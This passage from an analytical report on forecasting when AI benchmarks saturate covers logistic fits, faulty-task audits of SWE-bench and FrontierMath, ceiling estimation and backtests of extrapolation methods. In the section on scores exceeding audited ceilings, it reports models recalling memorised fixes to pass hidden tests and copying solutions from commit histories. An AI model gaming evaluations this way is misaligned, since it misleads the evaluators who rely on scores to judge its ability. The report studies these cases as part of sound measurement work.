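| | May to Sep 2026 | 48% to 97.6% | 12.4 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best reported | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | 71.7% to 80.9% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
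| | Dec 2025 to Apr 2026 | 80.9% to 93.9% | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one harness | Aug 2025 to Feb 2026 | 69.0% to 78.8% | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| | Feb to Jul 2026 | 78.8% to 97.0% | 3.6 | 0.43 |
| GPQA Diamond | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | 87.7% to 93% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| | Dec 2025 to Apr 2026 | 93% to 94.5% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 to Mar 2023 | 43.9% to 86.4% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| | Mar 2023 to Dec 2024 | 86.4% to 91.8% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

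Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed more than the logistic curve predicts. From February to September 2026, the score's log-odds rose by an average of 0.18 a month, less than a third of the earlier pace. The slight pickup after July amounts to three of the 120 tasks, which is within sampling error. If the ceiling were 97% instead of 100%, the later pace would be 0.28 a month, still less than half the earlier one. But the slowdown would be smaller if the scores used here included the 97.9% that IntuitionLabs lists for Confluence Lab's system.

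Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 sped up instead, despite a slow patch in the middle. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, during the final stretch, which could explain part of the acceleration. If seven of the original 50 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 48% score in May would have been 24 of 43 solvable problems, or 56%, and the final pace would drop from 0.95 to 0.87. Faulty problems on that scale would explain only a small part of the rise from 0.14.

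On MMLU, the ceiling explains most of the slowdown. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating. Assuming a ceiling of 93.5%, progress slowed only slightly, from 0.09 log-odds a month up to March 2023 to 0.07 afterwards. Scores flattened later, and Lee notes that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, below the 91.8% that o1 had reached in December 2024.

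GPQA Diamond is the closest to a steady logistic path, though its last stretch covers only 1.5 points, or three questions.

Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-shape) and a straight line to the frontier scores on five benchmarks. He chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower values are better.

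| Benchmark | Frontier points | Best-fitting curve | Estimated ceiling | AIC advantage over the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 12.9 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | – | – |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | – | – |

A straight line means that scores rose at a constant rate, without slowing near the top. It fits the MATH scores clearly better than the logistic curve does, by 7.5 AIC units, but its advantage on GSM8K is less than one unit. The estimated ceilings are less trustworthy than the shapes. The estimate for HumanEval is impossible, and models had already passed the one for GPQA Diamond by the end of 2025. A curve can bend for reasons unrelated to the ceiling, and seven to ten data points are too few to tell whether the ceiling caused the bend.

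These examples show that progress doesn't always slow near the ceiling after adjusting for the logistic shape. They can't show how often it does, because there are so few of them and the same small group of 2026 models produced several of the endings. They also don't establish a typical pace. At the rates seen on stretches that began near or above 80%, going from 80% to 90% would take from two months (SWE-bench Verified in 2026) to 30 months (MMLU).

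### When SWE-bench Verified passed 90%

Published accounts seem to disagree about SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, while Epoch AI, in an analysis of a forecasting survey, gives 80.9% as the best score at the end of 2025.

The two figures use different scales. Stanford HAI's refers to a chart that shows each score as a percentage of the human baseline, which models were still below, according to the same passage. If a score of about 81% was close to 100% of the baseline, the baseline must have been only a little above 81%. The highest raw score listed in Stanford HAI's report is 76.8%, as of February 2026. That is lower than Epoch AI's figure because the list includes only models that ran in one shared agent setup.

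The earliest published score above 90% appears to be 93.9%, which Anthropic reported on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. The figure is an average over five trials. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. Independent scores above 90% followed in July, when Vals AI used its harness to test Claude Opus 5 and reported 97.0%.

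If we count Anthropic's own figure, SWE-bench Verified took 20 months from launch to reach 90%, rather than the 23 months based on independent scores. The median for the 13 benchmarks with crossing dates stays at 25 months. SWE-bench Verified's time from 80% to 90% also changes little, from three months to about four, because the best reported score had passed 80% by December 2025.

A jump of 13 points could mean that the model had seen the answers, since the tasks come from public software repositories. Anthropic found some signs of this, including a solution that reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference solution. The company used another model to estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks. At its main cutoff, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three related benchmarks, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank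 by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the jump, although Anthropic ran the check on its own model and calls its detectors imperfect.

### Why some endings are slow and others fast

A few very hard tasks can slow progress near the ceiling. If a benchmark has 90 tasks of equal difficulty and 10 that are six units harder on the Rasch scale, the best system's ability has to improve by 2.1 units to raise the score from 80% to 90%. If all 100 tasks were equally difficult, 0.81 units would be enough. At a steady rate of improvement, the hard tasks make the rise from 80% to 90% take 2.6 times as long.

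Under the Rasch model, unequal difficulty never makes the score's log-odds rise faster than ability does. How fast the score rises with ability depends on the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving a task. For a given score, this average is highest when every task has the same p. If a score rises slowly and then speeds up near the ceiling, therefore, either ability rose faster or many of the remaining tasks were similar enough for one better model to solve them together. Either could explain the pattern on FrontierMath Tier 4.

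SWE-bench Verified looked like a benchmark where scores might slow down near the ceiling in this way. Epoch AI reports that at the end of 2025, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, but the highest reported score for a single model was 80.9%. Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores hadn't come closer to 90%, since it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

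Vals AI sorts tasks by estimated completion time and lists the share that each model solved, so its results can show whether the longest tasks were the obstacle. The next table compares Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.4% overall, with Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0%.

| Completion time | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 5 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% | 1.9 |
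| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% | – |

Opus 4.5 failed about 118 tasks. Only about 28 of them were in the two longest groups, and more than half were in the group of 15 minutes to an hour. Between the two models, the log-odds rose by broadly similar amounts in the three larger groups, so no block of long tasks was holding the score down. However, completion time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, and some short tasks may be very hard for other reasons.

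New training methods can also change the pace. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,000 versions of openly available models. For a given amount of computing power used in initial training, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed. This attainable score followed an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of that computing power increased. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

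On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the old curve still fit the newer models well. On the Level 5 problems of the MATH benchmark, newer models scored above the old curve for the same amount of computing. In the same study, later training stages, which teach a model to follow instructions or reason, raised scores much more in mathematics than on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. Better training methods are therefore a plausible cause of fast gains near the ceiling in mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because the attainable score on the Level 5 problems was only 54%, far below the ceiling, even with a large amount of training computation (10^24 operations).

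A developer can also raise a score without retraining the model, by letting it use more computing during the test. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's larger computing budget added 0.81 log-odds, equivalent to a rise from 80% to 90%. More recently, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, under the standard time limits, and 92.1% when Anthropic extended the limits to four hours and applied the maintainers' latest corrections to the tasks. Because Anthropic made both changes together, the gain from extra time alone is unknown.

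Changing the harness has a similar effect. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the shared minimal harness and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. The difference is 0.38 log-odds, or more than four months of progress at the pace of late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. A forecaster who combined Epoch AI's scores from before and after that month would count any gain from the upgrade as model progress.

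Developers' interest in a benchmark can speed up or slow down progress near the ceiling. Epoch AI writes that many laboratories optimised their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, which should speed up progress while the benchmark is prominent. Interest is hard to measure, however. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation once they accounted for its age.

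Developers also lose interest in a benchmark as scores near its ceiling. Lee presumes that companies stopped reporting MMLU because scores had stopped improving. Developers began leaving SWE-bench Verified as its scores approached the ceiling. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that they were moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and that CAIS would track it on its dashboard instead. Vals AI has since stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models.

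### Why progress comes in jumps

The frontier score changes only when someone publishes a better result, usually at the release of a new model, so it rises in steps, and a smooth curve describes only its average path. On SWE-bench Verified, the best reported score stayed at 80.9% from the end of 2025 through February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. It then rose to 93.9% in a single announcement, an increase of 1.29 log-odds, which is larger than the increase from 80% to 90%.

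The steps also make any measured pace sensitive to its start and end dates. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified did not change between December 2025 and March 2026, but extending the period by one week into April gives a four-month average of 0.32 log-odds a month. Kaliaperumal's figure of 5.8-fold yearly growth averages over such changes. His straight-line fit to 14 scores from mixed harnesses explains 78% of the variation in log-odds, which is compatible with long pauses and sudden jumps.

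One release can raise the top scores on many benchmarks on the same day. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 comparisons in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and found that the model led in 17, by a median of 13.1 points. It adds that nobody had independently verified the figures.

The size of the step varied widely between benchmarks. The next table compares Mythos Preview with the best other model in Anthropic's summary.

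| Benchmark | Best other model | Mythos Preview | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% | 77.8% | 0.94 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 44.4% | 56.8% | 0.50 |
| OSWorld | 75.0% | 79.6% | 0.26 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 94.5% | 0.04 |

The largest steps were in programming, so a forecaster can't apply the gain on one benchmark to another. The shared release date also means forecasts for different benchmarks tend to fail together. If a developer delays a strong model by three months, every forecast that relied on it will be too early.

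Near a threshold, the timing of the next release can matter more than the average pace. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 85%, the threshold is 90%, and a strong new model typically adds 0.5 log-odds. The next such release would raise the score to about 90.3%. At an average pace of 0.1 log-odds a month, a smooth curve would reach 90% in 4.6 months. If the release is due in two months, the score will probably cross the threshold then, provided the gain is at least typical. A gain of 0.4 would raise the score to only 89.4%, and it would take another model to cross the threshold.

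## How can a forecaster find a benchmark's real ceiling?

A forecaster can usually only estimate a range for the ceiling. The share of tasks that at least one model has solved gives a rough lower bound. An audit shows how many tasks are faulty, but subtracting those from 100% can put the ceiling too low, because models often pass tasks that auditors consider broken. On SWE-bench Verified, the subtraction gives a ceiling of about 84%, but Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% six weeks after the audit came out.

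### How faulty tasks change the score

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key, which marks correct answers wrong. A task can also be ambiguous, so that two answers are defensible but the key accepts only one. Some benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers, and it can also mark correct answers wrong.

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests to grade answers, and these tests may check for details that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. The model sees a bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In the other, the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the task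 describes only one.

Some faults raise scores instead. If the tests check only part of a requested feature, an incomplete solution passes. An audit that counts such tasks as broken therefore overstates how far the ceiling has fallen.

### What a lower ceiling does to the timing

With a ceiling C of 93%, the formula for a lowered ceiling, ln(p/(C − p)), gives the distance from 80% to 90% as follows.

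1. At 80%, the ratio is 0.80/0.13 = 6.15, and its logarithm is 1.82.
2. At 90%, the ratio is 0.90/0.03 = 30, and its logarithm is 3.40.
3. The distance is 3.40 − 1.82 = 1.58, compared with 0.81 for a ceiling of 100%.

At the same pace, the stretch takes about twice as long. The table below uses Kaliaperumal's estimated pace for SWE-bench Verified, 0.146 units a month.

| Ceiling | Distance from 80% to 90% | Months needed |
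|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 5.5 |
| 97% | 1.01 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 1.22 | 8.3 |
| 93% | 1.58 | 10.8 |
| 91% | 2.52 | 17.2 |
| 90% or lower | – | never |

A small change in the ceiling shifts the estimate most when the ceiling is just above the threshold. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97% adds less than a month and a half, while lowering it from 93% to 91% adds more than six months.

A forecaster who changes the ceiling should also remeasure the past pace. Suppose a score took 9.5 months to rise from 50% to 80%. That is 0.146 units a month with a ceiling of 100%, but 0.176 with a ceiling of 93%. If the ceiling is 93%, rising from 80% to 90% takes nine months at the higher pace. A forecaster who kept the pace measured against 100% would predict 10.8 months, which is too long.

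### What the audits found

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details, 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems. These faults had survived a screening in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500.

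OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%), with five engineers reviewing each flagged task. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

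Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true number could be higher. But a separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on LessWrong, estimated that only 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

FrontierMath shows how far off an early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in 2024, mathematicians reviewed a random subsample of problems a second time and found errors in about one in 20, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected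 problems and 12 removed. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

### Flawed does not mean unsolvable

59.4% of 138 tasks is 82. If no system could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. That ceiling looked plausible in February 2026, when the best reported score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

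There was already evidence that models could solve some of the 82 flawed tasks. The models in Epoch AI's tests had together solved 87% of the problems, or about 435, so they must have solved at least 17 of the flawed ones. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. OpenAI didn't say whether these were among the 82, but if they were, the ceiling would rise to about 90%.

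Later scores showed that 84% was not a hard limit. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it passed about 485 tasks. Even if it passed all 418 tasks outside the flawed group, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. A forecaster who had treated 84% as a hard limit in February would have given a score of 90% almost no chance.

The next table shows the same subtraction for other benchmarks and compares the result with the best reported score on the same version. The two FrontierMath rows cover the problems before they were corrected, and the MMLU row uses Lee's estimate of the error rate.

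| Benchmark | Faulty tasks | Ceiling if no system can pass them | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 83.6% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 30% | about 70% | 80.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 57% | at least 52.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 38% | 62% | 48% |
| MMLU | about 6.5% | 93.5% | about 93% |

Scores passed the estimated ceiling on both programming benchmarks, but not on the benchmarks with fixed answers. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the likely reason is that a model can sometimes infer the function name a test expects from conventions in the surrounding code. OpenAI concedes that some models might do this in the `get_annotation` task. A model can't infer a wrong answer in a mathematics answer key this way. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of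 guessing one at under 1%.

Low-coverage tests explain only part of the excess on SWE-bench Pro. The engineers gave low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the estimated ceiling to between 75% and 77%, still below the best model's score of 80.3%. That model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that auditors considered broken for other reasons.

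Another explanation is that the models were trained on the answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories that AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI tested for this by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. In one flawed task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and added it because hidden tests might check for it.

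A model can also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

Nobody has published how much each of these contributed. Anthropic's memorisation check covered only Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, so memorisation could still have inflated both models' scores. The auditors may also have labelled too many tasks as broken.

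The cause matters less for forecasting the score than for judging ability. In a question about whether a published score will reach 90%, memorised solutions normally count like any others, unless the rules exclude them. The relevant ceiling for the forecast is therefore the highest score the grading will give, including undeserved passes.

### From an audit to a range of ceilings

An audit is more useful if the forecaster also knows u, the share of faulty tasks that even the best systems keep failing. If f is the share of all tasks that are faulty, the ceiling is 1 − f × u.

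Past scores put an upper limit on u. Claude Opus 5 failed about 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed tasks, u would be only 15/82, or 18%. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model failed 144 tasks, and about 219 are flawed, so u is at most 144/219, or 66%. Both limits could fall as models improve.

Suppose the frontier score on a new programming benchmark is 80%, and an audit finds that 12% of the tasks are faulty. At 0.146 units a month, the estimated time to reach 90% depends heavily on u.

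| Share of faulty tasks that stay out of reach | Ceiling | Months from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 97.8% | 6.4 |
| 66% | 92.1% | 12.8 |
| 100% | 88.0% | never |

A forecaster should give each of these cases a probability. The two SWE-bench results justify putting most of the probability on the first two rows for a programming benchmark with public source code. The last row deserves much more probability when the benchmark consists of unpublished mathematics problems.

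### Four ways to estimate the ceiling

| Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Experts audit a random sample | Ceiling too high, because reviewers miss subtle errors |
| Experts audit tasks that models often fail | Ceiling too low, because later models pass some of the flawed tasks |
| Count the tasks that any model has ever solved | Too low while models are improving, too high if lucky guesses count |
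| Look for strong models that agree with each other but not with the key | Ceiling too low, because models share mistakes |

A random sample is the only one of these that directly gives an error rate for the whole benchmark, but its accuracy depends on how carefully the reviewers work. The second review of FrontierMath found errors in only one problem in 20, which bad luck can't explain. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would contain one or no faulty problems only about three times in 10,000. Epoch AI added problems after 2024, so the two rates don't describe exactly the same set, but the reviewers most likely missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and an expert could easily overlook a small error in a problem that takes hours to solve.

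Auditing only the tasks that models fail is more efficient, because a task that models solve every time doesn't lower the ceiling. But the resulting percentage of flawed tasks applies only to the tasks audited. Applying 59.4% to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would give a ceiling of about 41%, which models had passed before the audit began.

Forecasters don't need experts to count the problems that at least one model has solved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) applied this method to the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. One run of GPT-5 solved 29% of them, and 32 runs together solved 46%. The gain from doubling the number of runs shrank each time, from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% no matter how many times it tried. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts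 at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

Adding runs of other models brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. To estimate the limit, Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for the remaining models. This gave 70%. It assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, so it concluded that the other 20% were sound but too hard for the models of the time.

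The June 2026 correction changes that conclusion. It dealt with errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%, the same as the share that no model had solved. Faulty problems may therefore account for most of what looked like a limit on ability. The faulty and unsolved problems can't have been exactly the same ones, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still failed 13% of the corrected set in June 2026, so some sound problems were probably unsolved in 2025, and some of the 165 solved ones were probably faulty.

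The number of problems that at least one model has solved also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved 13 of Tier 4's 48 private problems before GPT-5.2 Pro raised the total to 17, or 35%. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38% by itself, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On SWE-bench Verified, the models in Epoch AI's earlier tests had together solved 87% of the problems, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.0%. A forecaster who uses the share solved so far as the ceiling will set it too low if stronger models are coming.

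On multiple-choice tests, the method overestimates the ceiling instead. A system that guesses at random among four options will get 94% of the questions right at least once in ten attempts, whether or not the answer key is correct. Epoch AI limits its argument to benchmarks on which guessing scores close to zero.

Comparing strong models' answers with the answer key takes little effort and can find errors that human reviewers miss. If several models independently give the same answer and the key differs, the key may be wrong. But models aren't very independent. Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that of the 165 problems solved by at least one group, 140 were solved by two or more. Models with such similar strengths may also make the same mistakes.

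Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and three models agree on the correct answer to 60% of those questions. Suppose they also agree on a wrong answer to 1% of the questions with correct keys. If a key is flagged whenever the models agree on a different answer, about 76% of the flagged keys are wrong. If that 1% is instead 5%, only 39% of the flagged keys are wrong. The flagged questions are therefore a good list for experts to check, but counting them gives a poor estimate of the error rate. The method also misses any wrong key that the models have memorised.

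Combining the methods works better than using any one alone. The share of problems ever solved gives a lower bound on the ceiling, provided that guessing and leaked answers are rare. Experts can then examine the remaining problems, starting with those where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much higher scores will go.

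### Why a human baseline is not a ceiling

A human baseline records how well particular people did under particular conditions, and models can exceed it. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems from the research organisation METR, sets the score of human experts at 1. By the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13, although it covered only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum for each problem and put the highest possible score at about 1.82. Some participants in the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed predicted scores above that maximum, probably because they hadn't considered it.

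A task can be unfair even if humans have a perfect score on it. In SWE-bench Verified, the original developers' fixes pass every test because the tests came with the fixes, but another competent engineer given only the bug report could still fail those tests.

### When a correction raises the ceiling

Correcting a benchmark can raise scores without any change in the models. Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board on the new version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the original Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored about 75% on the corrected version.

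The correction probably explains most, but not all, of that rise. A score of 35.4% means GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 that remain, or 71%. The rest of the gain must come from chance or a different test set-up, since the 75% comes from Epoch AI's own harness at maximum reasoning effort.

Dividing a model's old score by the old ceiling does not reliably predict its new score. For GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, this gives 35.4/62, or 57%, which is far too low. On Tiers 1–3 it gives 51.7/57, or about 90%, which is probably too high, because the leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 87%.

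The correction also changes estimates of how fast models progressed on Tier 4. Assuming a ceiling of 100% throughout, the pace rose from 0.14 log-odds a month in early 2026 to 0.95 between May and September, a factor of nearly seven. If all 19 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the original ceiling was 62%, and the pace rose from 0.24 to 0.62, a factor of about 2.5. To avoid mistaking a correction for progress, a forecaster can start a new series at the correction, or connect the old and new series using models tested on both versions with the same harness.

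## Which extrapolation methods have been tested?

Researchers have tested extrapolating benchmark scores from model release dates, training compute, or a separate measure of general capability. In the most direct comparison, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got the smallest errors by predicting general capability from release dates and then converting it to a benchmark score. This method missed by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that used dates alone. Their published forecasts for January 2026 did somewhat worse, at 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench.

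### How the methods work

The simplest method fits a curve to scores and dates.

1. List the models that set a record on the benchmark, with their release dates.
2. Fit a logistic curve, score = σ(a × date + b), where σ converts log-odds back into a score.
3. Extend the curve to the date in question, or find the date at which it reaches the threshold.

A forecaster can instead use training computation, replacing the date with the logarithm of the number of operations used to train each model. The forecaster must then also predict how much computation developers will use in the future, and most leading developers no longer publish how much they used to train their current models.

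These are one-step methods. A two-step method adds a measure of general capability in between.

1. Choose a capability measure that is available for many models.
2. Fit a straight line to the capability of record-setting models over time (or against training computation).
3. Fit a logistic curve that converts capability into a score on the benchmark, using all models, weak and strong.
4. Extend the line to the date in question and convert the result into a score.

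The extra step lets the forecaster use data from every model scored on a benchmark, rather than only the few that set records, to estimate how capability translates into scores. The method assumes that this relationship is the same for the best models as for the others.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two capability measures. One is the first principal component of models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found in 2024 that this component accounts for about 80% of the variation in a set of models' benchmark scores.

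The other measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer, and the site calculates ratings from these choices. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Each measure has a weakness for long-range forecasts. The principal component stops rising once models saturate the benchmarks it is built from. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are relative to the other models on the site, so a rating of 1,400 may mean something different in two years.

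### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods. Each predicted benchmark scores from either date or training computation, and did so directly, through Elo or through the principal component. They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of openly available models.

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then ran an expanding-window backtest, fitting each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The next table shows the root-mean-square errors in percentage points, counting only record-setting models. This measure gives large misses extra weight.

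| Route to the score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a capability measure as an intermediate step made forecasts based on release date more accurate, but using Elo this way raised the error of forecasts based on computation from 11.9 to 19.7 points. Release date may predict well because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs.

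The backtest is too small to rank the best methods. With three test periods and six benchmarks, each figure averages at most 18 results, and fewer where a period contained no record-setting model. The 1.3-point difference between the two best methods could easily be chance. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues used each model's actual capability as the input to the conversion curve, so only that last step could introduce error. The error was 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with Elo. The test covered all models, not only record-setters, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. They suggest, however, that even a perfect forecast of general capability would leave an error of several points on any one benchmark.

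### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo for their own forecasts, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They made two versions, which differ in how much effort is spent on getting the best score out of a model (elicitation).

The low-elicitation version used 17 models that the researchers ran in a simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The high-elicitation version added the best published results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. For RE-Bench, the researchers had only METR's scores for eight models, which were run with little elicitation.

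Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (expert = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The two high-elicitation forecasts have a combined root-mean-square error of 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest, but they were still much more accurate than assuming no change. The best Cybench score was 35% when the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed began, so a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a no-change forecast would have been 9 points too low even if it started from o3's 71.7%.

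The two RE-Bench scores are not directly comparable, so the apparent large miss may be misleading. The 0.73 is for models with little elicitation, while the 1.13 is the best score from any set-up, on five of the seven problems.

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much further off than the high-elicitation one. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.4% in Vals AI's minimal harness, 22 points above the forecast of 54%. That harness isn't identical to the one the forecast was based on, but both are deliberately simple. The forecast assumed that models would still need an elaborate harness to do well, but by the end of 2025 the best reported score was less than five points above the minimal-harness score.

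Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. They used bootstrapping to get a range of dates, randomly resampling their data 10,000 times and refitting the curves each time.

| Milestone | Median forecast | 95% range | First recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, low elicitation | January 2028 | – | by July 2026 |
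| Cybench 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | about February 2026 |
| RE-Bench score of 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by December 2025 |

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a month early if Anthropic's own score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview counts. With independent scores, the date is July 2026, four months after the median but still well inside the range. Progress before then didn't match the forecast, though. The forecast for January was too high, and a single model then added 13 points in April. If Anthropic had not published that result, the method would have looked several months too optimistic.

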